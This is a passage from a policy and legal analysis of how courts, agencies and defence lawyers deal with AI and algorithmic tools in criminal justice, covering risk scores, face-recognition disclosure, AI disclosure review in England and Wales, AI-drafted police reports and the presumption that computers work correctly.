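OMB's deadline for the safeguards was 3 April 2026. DHS published an update in July that generally filled in the missing sections, but FedScoop found that some entries had become less informative. Customs and Border Protection stopped classifying an identity app for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason, and removed its earlier description of the app's safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status and deleted the safeguard fields from its entry.

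The entry for ELITE never had such fields, because they aren't required for a tool that DHS decides isn't high-impact. That classification relies on human review, which DHS hasn't documented. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out that the public still doesn't know how accurate ELITE is, what training officers receive or what the human review involves. They also doubt whether anyone can challenge the classification.

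Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, goes further and calls independent review of an AI output a myth, because nobody can unsee the output. That seems too strong. Judges and detectives can't unsee a colleague's opinion either, and they sometimes reject it. Froude's example of a border surveillance tower is more persuasive. The tower alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. An agent can look at the image and decide it shows a cow, but can't review the people the tower failed to flag. ELITE's map could have the same effect. Officers can check a lead, but the map has already influenced which neighbourhood they are in.

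### What judges do with risk scores

The Oregon officers were working quickly, and one testified to a verbal target of eight arrests a day. Judges usually have more time and more information, so their decisions are a fairer test of whether people can check a score.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, using 1,891 cases from a trial of the PSA, the points-based score described earlier, at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the score in about half of the cases, chosen at random. On average, seeing it made little difference to the judge's decisions or to how defendants behaved afterwards. There were hints that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, effects that would partly cancel out in the average.

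A trial of this size can miss small effects. If about three-quarters of defendants in each group go home without having to pay bail, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 945) ≈ 0.04

or about four percentage points either way. The score could have changed a few decisions in every hundred without the trial detecting it.

In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to test whether the score made decisions about cash bail more accurate. They found no improvement, but they also found that following the algorithm's recommendation automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. This is fairly good evidence that the judge contributed something the score lacked, and also evidence that the score contributed little.

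Scores had more influence on sentencing in Virginia. The state introduced a risk assessment in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) compared sentences before and after the change. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

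One reason was that judges continued to give young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores implied. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges tend to see it as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame. A model built only to predict crime cannot assess how much punishment someone deserves, so here the judges did supply the missing judgement.

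Other departures are harder to defend. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied bail in Kentucky, where the law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined overrides in another bail system and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have.

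Taken together, the studies don't support the claim that judges simply obey the machine, nor do they show that judges are good at finding its mistakes.

### Reviewing a language model's advice

A judge can weigh a score against the rest of the file, but a language model can produce a fluent account of the file itself, which may be harder to resist. Researchers have mostly tested this outside the justice system. Doctors may be the closest comparison, since they also make serious decisions from incomplete records.

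Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written cases and access to a language model's advice. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on some cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with about 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The sample is small, but all the doctors had training in using AI and knew that such models make mistakes.

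Making the model explain itself, though a natural remedy, can make people more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found this effect among 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even though the extra length didn't make it more accurate.

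In the maze-solving experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people caught more of the AI's errors when the explanation made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze themselves. This fits the result on sources. A prison manager would probably find a link to the disciplinary report behind each statement in an AI summary more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

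### Does oversight make bad tools look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He thinks requiring it can do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the justification and evidence before the tool went into use.

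Defenders of oversight can reply that judges often depart from scores, as they did in Virginia and Kentucky, and that removing the human would have made decisions worse in Dane County. Requiring proof in advance also does harm if it delays a tool that is better than unaided judgement, which has many faults.

The reply rebuts the claim that people always defer to machines, but Green's main claim is that oversight doesn't reliably correct errors, and the evidence on overrides supports it. In Dane County, a judge at a bail hearing turned out to be a competent check on the PSA, but that is almost no evidence about an ICE officer with a phone in a car park, who works in very different conditions. Green's demand for evidence about the particular tool and reviewers therefore seems reasonable, at least when someone's liberty is at stake.

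### How to tell whether a review was real

The easiest part of a human review to measure is how long it took. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through an automated system. Cigna disputed the account. No one can read a medical file, or a prisoner's, in 1.2 seconds. A long review proves less, since the official may have left the file open without reading it.

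What the reviewer saw also matters. Kupor's memo says that an AI output should identify the documents it relies on, that the official should be able to open them, and that the agency should check accuracy by sampling. An official who has only the AI's summary can judge whether it is coherent but can't tell whether it leaves out a doctor's letter. Agencies could also ask reviewers to record a provisional view before they see the recommendation, which would show whether the recommendation changed their minds.

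The reviewer needs the power to disagree, and disagreeing shouldn't be much more work than agreeing. ICE's New York officers lost part of that power in practice when the agency removed release from the program's possible recommendations. Smaller obstacles can also discourage disagreement. Documents that Privacy International obtained suggested that UK caseworkers using IPIC had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An agency that wants a record of disagreements should therefore ask for reasons whether the reviewer accepts or rejects a recommendation.

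A count of departures means little by itself. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. Three reviewers each depart from 90 of them:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody departs | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Mediocre | 45 | 45 | 100 |
| Random | 9 | 81 | 172 |

All three reviewers depart from 9% of recommendations. The careful reviewer removes most of the errors, the mediocre one leaves the total unchanged, and the random one greatly increases it. The difference is how often they depart from wrong recommendations compared with right ones. The careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and about 1% of the right ones, while the random reviewer rejects 9% of each.

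To measure this, an agency has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can plant known errors in practice cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, or have a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. Checking recommendations against later outcomes is less reliable for decisions about liberty, because nobody finds out whether a person who stayed in custody would have offended if released.

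All of this depends on honest records. In Oregon, Judge Kasubhai later held hearings on whether ICE was obeying the February order. *Judge calls for more ICE agents on witness stand* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the judge found that an officer had lied in an official arrest record and that the agency's reports on warrantless arrests were unreliable. Live questioning helped expose the lie, and Kasubhai wrote that written declarations are "insufficient on their own when witnesses are willing to lie". An automatic log of which files an official opened, and when, is harder to invent afterwards than a paragraph of reasons, but someone still has to ask the official how they interpreted those files.

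## What can a defence lawyer demand?

The prosecution, the police or a software company usually holds the records that would show how a recommendation was produced and whether anyone checked it. A defence lawyer obtains them through disclosure. The disclosure rules developed around witness statements and laboratory reports, and courts are still deciding how they apply to software that only suggested a suspect or sorted millions of documents.

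Washington State and Maryland require the authorities by law to tell defendants about a face search. Elsewhere in the United States, police may leave the software out of their paperwork, as they did in Tolbert's case. It therefore makes sense for a defence lawyer to ask at the start of every case which programs anyone used to identify, score or write about the client.

### Favourable evidence and discovery

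*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires US prosecutors to hand over evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. Favourable evidence includes anything that undermines a prosecution witness. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome of the case. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors must also find out what the police working on the case know.

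This disclosure duty is hard to apply to software. A prosecutor who has never seen the other candidates returned by a face search can't tell whether they would help the defence. Courts often apply the test only after a conviction at trial, and most US defendants plead guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that before a defendant agrees to a plea deal, prosecutors need not disclose evidence that merely undermines their witnesses.

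A defence lawyer may be unable to obtain a company's files at all. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division cited its earlier decision in *State v. Robertson*, a drink-driving case in which the defendant sought repair records for a breath-testing machine. The court had held that *Brady* did not extend to documents held by the private contractor that maintained the machine.

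Discovery rules require more disclosure than *Brady* does, and they differ between courts. Rule 16 of the federal criminal rules lets the defence inspect documents and data that the government holds if they are material to preparing the defence. New Jersey has an "open file" system, where the main test is relevance. A request for details of a face search is therefore more likely to succeed there than in many other places, and New Jersey's courts have produced most of the useful rulings.

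### The trade-secret objection

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division had to decide whether a murder defendant could see the source code of TrueAllele, the human-readable instructions that make up the program. TrueAllele interprets DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. It had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the code as a trade secret.

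Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert, said the code had about 170,000 lines. At ten lines an hour, reading it would take about eight and a half working years. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect it, but only while a company representative watched and a camera recorded. The expert could take notes only with pen and paper, and breaking the terms would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The defence expert, a systems engineer, objected that nobody could review the code rigorously without being able to run it.

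The court decided that Pickett should have the code under a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it. It required defendants to show a "particularized need" before they get such code. To decide whether they have, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including any expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

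Earlier code reviews had influenced the judges. In 2017, outside experts examined a New York program called FST after a federal judge gave access to its code. They found that the program, which the authorities had used in thousands of prosecutions, did not work as intended. The opinion also cites coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix (2021) replied that the supporting briefs had made some incorrect statements about its software.

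Rebecca Wexler, a US legal scholar, argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies in criminal cases should have no trade-secret privilege, which would let them withhold relevant evidence. Wexler notes that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, and criminal defendants are rarely competitors. Competing businesses routinely disclose secrets under protective orders in civil cases, so there seems little reason to give someone facing prison less access. Wexler also describes a New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who found a wrong answer on the form behind his COMPAS score but could not show how much it mattered, because the weights were secret, as they were in *Loomis*.

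The vendors' main reply is that the code is irrelevant. Cybergenetics (2022) argues that scientists test a program by running it on data, and that defence experts can do this with TrueAllele for free. Perlin said in *Pickett* that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that secrecy gave the company an advantage over them. Cybergenetics now also lets legal teams request the code if they sign a confidentiality agreement, according to *TrueAllele® Source Code Access*.

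Testing a program on hundreds of samples with known contributors is probably a better way to judge its accuracy than reading 170,000 lines of mathematics. But the results apply only to the version and kinds of sample tested. Upturn, an advocacy group, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. A lawyer with little money might therefore first request the version history and any tests on samples like the client's, then ask for the code if the tests don't cover the version and kind of sample in the case.

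Courts in other states have refused defendants access to the same program's code. In *People v Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a conviction that involved TrueAllele evidence, although the defence had never received the code. According to New York Appellate Digest (2022), the court ruled that the defendant was not entitled to the code either for the hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method or to confront the witnesses. A concurring opinion suggested that a court could grant access under a protective order in a future case. According to Midpage's *People v. Chubbs*, a California appeals court sided with prosecutors in 2015 because the defence had not shown how the code would help its challenge.

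The New Jersey and New York judges disagreed about what a court needs to know before it can assess a program. The New Jersey judges thought published studies could show that a method was sound without showing that the code carried it out correctly, while the New York judges thought a court could decide whether scientists accepted the method without seeing the code. The requirements for admitting such evidence are separate from the question of what the defence may see, but in these cases the answer to one largely settled the other.

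### When the software only produced a lead

Prosecutors present DNA results to the jury, but they often argue that the defence has no need to examine a face search, because it was just a lead and they won't mention it at trial. New Jersey's courts have rejected this argument twice.

Francisco Arteaga's case began with the robbery of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. A state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent their footage to the New York Police Department, where an analyst picked a still and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then chose Arteaga's picture from photo line-ups, though only one of them had been there during the robbery.

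The defence asked for 13 items, including the name and version of the software, its source code, its error rates, the original and edited photographs, the full list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two of them (the matched photograph with its score, and the list of candidates) and some handwritten notes. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the witnesses' identifications, not the software, had justified the arrest.

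The Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to produce the other 11 items. The court reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong person, the culprit would not have been in the line-up shown to the witness. It also treated the New York unit as part of the prosecution team, because the unit had run the search at New Jersey's request and had already supplied some of the results. Prosecutors had argued that it was "purely speculative" whether the material would help Arteaga, but the judges answered that nobody could know without seeing it.

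The ruling did little to help Arteaga. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors then said they could not provide the details, largely because the search was done in another state. Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial and pleaded guilty to get home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said that lawyers in other cases were still not getting the material and were being told to subpoena it themselves.

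In June 2026 the state's highest court narrowed the rule when it decided a murder case, *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). An informant who had not seen the shooting watched street-camera footage, named one of the men as "Fat Daddy" and gave police an Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through a face search. Prosecutors later gave the defence four pages of results from what seem to be two searches. Miles came eighth out of ten in one, and five pictures of him took the first five places in the other.

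The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case, and the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) declined to intervene. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that those items were not a checklist for every case. Prosecutors must tell Miles which face-search tools they used and how they used them. Miles must show a particularised need before he can obtain source code or other proprietary information. His lawyer had told the court that the code might not be relevant.

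The prosecution had argued that the informant would have led police to Miles anyway, but the court said the defence could use the material to undermine the people who identified Miles from footage, criticise the investigation and suggest that someone else was guilty. The defence would naturally start with the list of candidates in which Miles came eighth. If another candidate was the man in the Instagram picture, police may have attached the nickname to the wrong person, although that alone would not show who fired the gun.

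EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the ruling as requiring disclosure of any use of face recognition in criminal cases. EPIC is a privacy group that filed a brief in the case. The holding is a little narrower, because it concerns a defendant who already knew about the search, but the court added that such basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases".

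The appeals court in Arteaga's case left open what should happen if prosecutors can't or won't comply, and told the trial judge to devise a remedy if necessary. This may matter more than how many details prosecutors were told to produce. The court had refused to exclude the witnesses' identifications, so prosecutors who failed to produce the details would not automatically lose their main evidence.

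### Disclosure in England and Wales

In England and Wales, section 3 of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence. The police must record and keep relevant material, and a disclosure officer lists whatever the prosecution doesn't plan to use as evidence. The officer lists sensitive items separately, and the defence normally receives only the list of non-sensitive items. The prosecutor decides which items meet the test and keeps that decision under review as the case develops.

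The prosecution also prepares a Disclosure Management Document, which explains its approach to disclosure, including its lines of inquiry, the digital material it holds and how it is searching that material. Guidance already makes this document mandatory in Crown Court cases that the Crown Prosecution Service brings. It is the natural place for a defence lawyer to look for a mention of AI.

The government set out its plans for AI in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), a response to reviews by the barrister Jonathan Fisher and the retired judge Brian Leveson. The paper addresses the volume of documents, which averages more than four million in a fraud case, according to the Home Office's accompanying announcement, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Keir Starmer's government published both in July 2026 and has since left office, so keeping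 its promises is now up to its successor.

The response accepts Fisher's Recommendation 7, which would amend the code of practice for investigators. Police could use technology to find relevant material and pick out items that may meet the disclosure test, and prosecutors could use it when reviewing a large volume of those items. There would be no expectation that someone looks at every item "in all cases".

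In the commentary *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, defence-side solicitor Eddison-Cook (2026) interprets this as official approval for identifying material "without any human review". That fairly describes what could happen to documents the software rejects, which might stay unread throughout the case. The text is more cautious about documents the software selects, calling technology an aid that does not replace legal duties or professional judgement. But it doesn't say how much of a document a prosecutor must read before deciding whether to disclose it, which the amended code will need to specify.

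Recommendation 6, which the government also accepts, would make clear in the Attorney General's guidelines that the section 3 test is objective. Material meets the test if it could reasonably be considered helpful to the defence, whatever the officer thought of it. A low relevance score from a program should therefore not justify refusing a defence request for a document.

The government is also piloting AI-written summaries for the schedules and aims to use them in all forces in 2027. Defence lawyers use these descriptions to decide what to ask for. If a summary describes a long message thread as a discussion of work shifts and omits the one message that supports an alibi, the lawyer may never ask to see it.

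The response promises less on openness about the tools. Under Recommendation 24, the Disclosure Management Document would describe the technology and the checks on its quality, and an officer would certify that colleagues had set it up correctly and operated it competently. The government agrees in principle that the document should contain more information, but it prefers "organisational wide assurance processes" to an officer's certificate. There is a case for this, since few detectives could honestly vouch for the inner workings of a language model. But the defence can't learn from a force's general approval of a product whether someone typed the wrong date range into it in a particular case.

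Fisher also proposed an Intensive Disclosure Regime for the most complex cases. The prosecution would give the court full details of how it had configured its software. Under Recommendation 34, a judge would hold a hearing to settle disputes and decide how the defence would get information about the tools, and possibly access to them. The government has committed only to "exploring a pilot".

Leveson's Recommendation 87 would let the defence propose search terms for unused material, subject to the judge's decision, and see the results. The government accepts the principle but wants more work on timing, cost and how this would operate with AI tools.

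Until then, a defence lawyer who thinks the software missed something can apply to the court under section 8 of the 1996 Act, after serving a defence statement. The lawyer must show reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution has material it should have disclosed, which is hard to do if nobody has read that material.

### What a random check can miss

Suppose a fraud case has four million documents, of which 2,000 meet the disclosure test, and the software finds 95% of those. It misses

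2,000 × 0.05 = 100

The prosecution then has officers read 1,500 of the rejected documents, chosen at random, to check its work. The number of missed documents they can expect to find is about

1,500 × 100 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 0.04

So there is about a 96% chance that the officers find none of the 100. (The rejected pile is slightly smaller than four million because it excludes what the software selected, but this barely changes the answer.) To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read nearly 120,000 documents, which would take one person about a year of work at a minute each.

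The officers might truthfully report that they checked 1,500 random documents and found no errors, but this would be weak evidence of how well the software works. It would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of missed documents is below roughly 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%. In a pile of nearly four million, that still allows almost 8,000 missed documents. If the software had found 1,900 and missed 8,000, it would have found only about 19% of what it should have. An error-free check of this size can't show whether the software finds 19% or 95%.

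A targeted check works much better. Suppose the defence proposes names, dates and slang that pick out 20,000 of the rejected documents, including 60 of the 100 missed ones. A random sample of 1,500 from those 20,000 would contain 4 or 5 missed documents on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. The numbers are invented, but the example is a good argument for Recommendation 87, because the defence often knows which words matter. The defence can also usefully request the results of a test on documents that people had already classified, which directly measures how many disclosable items the software finds.

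The objection is to presenting a small random check as proof that the software works. People reading the documents might not miss fewer, since tired officers skip things too, and no police force has the staff to read four million documents closely in every fraud case.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Some US police forces use language models to draft reports from the audio from officers' body cameras. The officer then edits and signs the draft. In January 2026, the Utah television station Fox 13 reported that a draft in Heber City described an officer turning into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. A sentence attributed to the wrong person would be much easier to miss than that error.

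The best way to find such errors is to compare the recording, the first draft and the signed report. If a damaging detail appears only in the signed report, the officer added it, perhaps from memory. If it appears in the draft but not in the recording, the model may have invented it. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One, a widely used product from the police supplier Axon, did not keep the first draft by default, which makes the comparison impossible.

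California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, sets rules for police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must state that AI was used and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report.

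The law requires agencies to keep these records but doesn't entitle the defence to receive them, so a lawyer still has to seek them under *Brady* and California's discovery statute. Prosecutors in California must hand over relevant statements by the witnesses they intend to call, but some may argue that this duty doesn't cover the draft, because under the law it does not count as the officer's statement. They would still have to disclose a draft that helped the defence. The audit trail need not record the instructions given to the model, its settings or the edits between the first draft and the signed version.

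### An itemised request

A defence lawyer could request the items below in a particular case. The New Jersey rulings bind only New Jersey's courts, but lawyers elsewhere can cite them as persuasive authority. The entries for England and Wales are mostly proposals that the government has accepted in principle.

| Item | Support | What remains contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Version:** the tool's name, maker, version number and date | *Miles* requires this for face searches. Recommendation 24 would put the technology in the Disclosure Management Document. | What happens if another state's police ran the search and won't supply the details |
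| **Settings:** cut-offs, filters, search terms and the scale of any score | *Miles* covers how the state used the tool, including its scores. The Intensive Disclosure Regime would cover configuration. | Whether a vendor can call some settings proprietary, and whether the new regime will happen |
| **Prompts:** all instructions given to a language model | Only the general rules: relevance in New Jersey, Rule 16 in federal courts, section 3 in England and Wales | Almost everything. None of these rulings deals with prompts, and vendors may claim their own built-in instructions as trade secrets. |
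| **Inputs:** original photographs, recordings and source documents | *Miles* covers the original search photograph. SB 524 requires a record of the footage used. | Access to sensitive material and other people's private data |
| **Rejected candidates:** other faces on the list, or documents the software set aside | *Arteaga* and *Miles* treat other candidates as relevant to whether someone else is guilty. Recommendation 87 would allow searches of unused material. | The privacy of the other candidates, and who pays for further searches |
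| **Error rates:** test results, preferably on similar images or documents | *Miles* includes key performance measures and published error rates. | Unpublished tests by the vendor |
| **Logs:** who ran the tool, when, and what it returned | *Miles* covers the analyst's report, name and qualifications. SB 524 requires a basic audit trail. | Full system logs, including the traces of AI agents |
| **Human edits:** changes to a photograph, summary or report | *Miles* covers edited search photographs. SB 524 preserves the first AI draft. | Versions between the first draft and the final report |
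| **Source code** | *Pickett*, under a protective order, if the defendant shows a particularised need | New York and California have refused it, and *Miles* postponed the question. |

A judge is more likely to grant a request that connects each item to an issue in the case. A request for "all records about the software" looks like a fishing expedition. It is much harder to refuse a request for the edited photograph when the lawyer explains that the analyst may have changed the suspect's face before running the search. A short expert declaration also helps. Arteaga had one when the court ordered the source code, but Miles did not.

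The lawyer should also write early to ask the police and the vendor to preserve everything on the list. In *Robertson*, the drink-driving case, the prosecution could not supply the breath-testing machine's data because routine recalibration had already erased it, and the conviction stood.

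## When should a court accept a machine's output as evidence?

Once the defence has obtained what records it can, it may ask the court to exclude the output. Its chances depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. US federal courts require anyone who calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable, but prosecutors can sometimes show a jury a program's output without calling one.

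### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

The law in England and Wales used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to prove a fact in a criminal case with a document from a computer had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

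In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case that depended on till rolls, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted evidence from a store detective who was familiar with the tills. The witness did not have to be a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the most common kind of error, in which a working computer processes wrong data, and that computer systems were becoming too complex to certify. Parliament agreed, and since 2000 the courts have applied a common-law (judge-made) presumption that the computer was operating correctly. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, paraphrased it in the foreword to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as "the computer is always right", unless someone can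 show it is not. If a party shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it was working.

### Rebutting the presumption from outside

Suppose a court has to decide whether a man broke a curfew, and the only evidence is an alert from the software that monitors his electronic tag. The alert records him leaving home at 2 a.m., but he says he was asleep.

The prosecution produces the alert and doesn't have to prove anything about the software. The man must then point to some sign of a fault. He can deny leaving home, but the alert is the reason for disbelieving him, so the court may rely on the alert to decide whether the alert was correct. He would have a stronger challenge with the error logs, a record of software updates and reports of false alerts from other homes.

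He has none of these. If the prosecution holds them, he can apply for disclosure, but he must show reasonable cause to believe that disclosable material exists. If the company holds them, he needs a witness summons and must show that the company probably has material evidence. Either way, he has to describe a fault before he has seen the records that would reveal it. If he gets the logs, he will need an expert to read them. A barrister at Doughty Street Chambers told a House of Lords committee that the gap between prosecution and defence in access to forensic expertise is widening.

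The prosecution might answer that the system is known to be reliable. Say it monitors 10,000 people. In one month, 30 of them break their curfew and the software catches them all, but it also produces false alerts for 20 people who stayed at home. It is right about 99.8% of the people it monitors. The share of its alerts that are false is

20 ÷ (30 + 20) = 40%

Courts see only people with alerts, so a system with a good overall record can still be wrong in a very high proportion of the cases that reach court.

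### What the Lords debated

The presumption that computers work correctly became notorious after sub-postmasters were prosecuted based on data from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs or automated fraud detection, but not material that a device merely captures or records. It counted text messages, digital photographs, breathalyser readouts and phone extraction reports as the second kind.

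The distinction makes sense for text messages but is odd for a breathalyser, which calculates its result. It may also be hard to apply to phones. The reform would not cover a report that copies someone's messages, but it ought to cover an AI tool's conclusions about which contacts matter. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project based at Northumbria Law School, proposed three tiers instead: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Courts would scrutinise the first tier most closely, and the burden of proof would move to the prosecution.

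The consultation closed in April 2025. With no sign of reform, peers tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. The February 2026 version of their amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have ended the presumption and required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment, arguing in *Victims and Courts Bill* that AI and deepfakes made it more important.

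Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, returned with a more flexible version on 10 March. It would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. It would also remove the presumption and require rules of court to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to contest the evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it.

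The minister, Baroness Levitt, called the amendment "extremely important" but preferred another route. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, got the impression from a meeting that Levitt would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. Parallel Parliament shows that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment but warned that much would depend on the detail of the rules and of new guidance for prosecutors. Levitt had invited the sponsors to stay involved, and Chakrabarti trusted them to accept. Arbuthnot pointed out that the presumption remained in place.

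The draft rules that followed are modest. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes*, they are meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 admits business records, broadly where the person who supplied the information could be expected to know it first-hand. Where a machine produces a statement from information a person supplied, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate. The committee approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged.

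Stricter compliance with these sections would help a defendant whose details had been typed in wrongly, but would do little for one whom a bad model had misjudged from correct details. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated. The committee probably couldn't have gone much further. In its *12 June 2026 minutes*, it agreed that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers is also common law, so it seems that only Parliament or the higher courts could remove it.

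### Should section 69 come back?

The best argument for bringing back section 69 is that the side with the logs and the engineers should have to prove the system worked. A company whose customers might need that proof would also have a reason to keep its error records. Arbuthnot, citing a letter from Levitt, said that France, Germany and India had stricter requirements and that criminal justice there still functioned. The comparison with India is less helpful than it seems, because Indian law relies on a certificate much like the one used under section 69.

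The main worry about requiring proof that a computer worked correctly is the number of cases affected. The Rule Committee warned of "potentially severe consequences" if this were required in every case that used a computer's output. In 2024 the previous government resisted a similar change, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Kidron, in remarks collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, drew the opposite conclusion, asking how computer evidence can remain above the law if it is so pervasive.

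Kidron's reply is a good reason to require some check, but a breath test and a face match shouldn't face the same one. Chakrabarti's March amendment deals with much of the volume problem, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only when someone raised a reasonable challenge. But a defendant with no access to the system may not be able to think of one. PROBabLE Futures' tiers would help such defendants, because the prosecution would have to justify the most complex systems from the start.

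A more basic problem with restoring section 69 for AI is that a computer can operate properly and still give the wrong answer. If the culprit isn't in the database, a face matcher that returns the closest lookalike is working as designed. An engineer could truthfully certify that it had no fault, but the certificate wouldn't help the man it wrongly matched. When software draws inferences, the court needs to know how often the software is wrong in cases like the one being heard. The American rule on experts comes closer to requiring that.

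### Rule 702 and the missing expert

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal trials, allows a qualified expert to testify if the party offering the evidence shows that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
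- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

An expert who used software to interpret mixed DNA might satisfy the third requirement with published studies. For the fourth, the expert would have to show that the sample in this case was not much smaller or more mixed than the samples in those studies.

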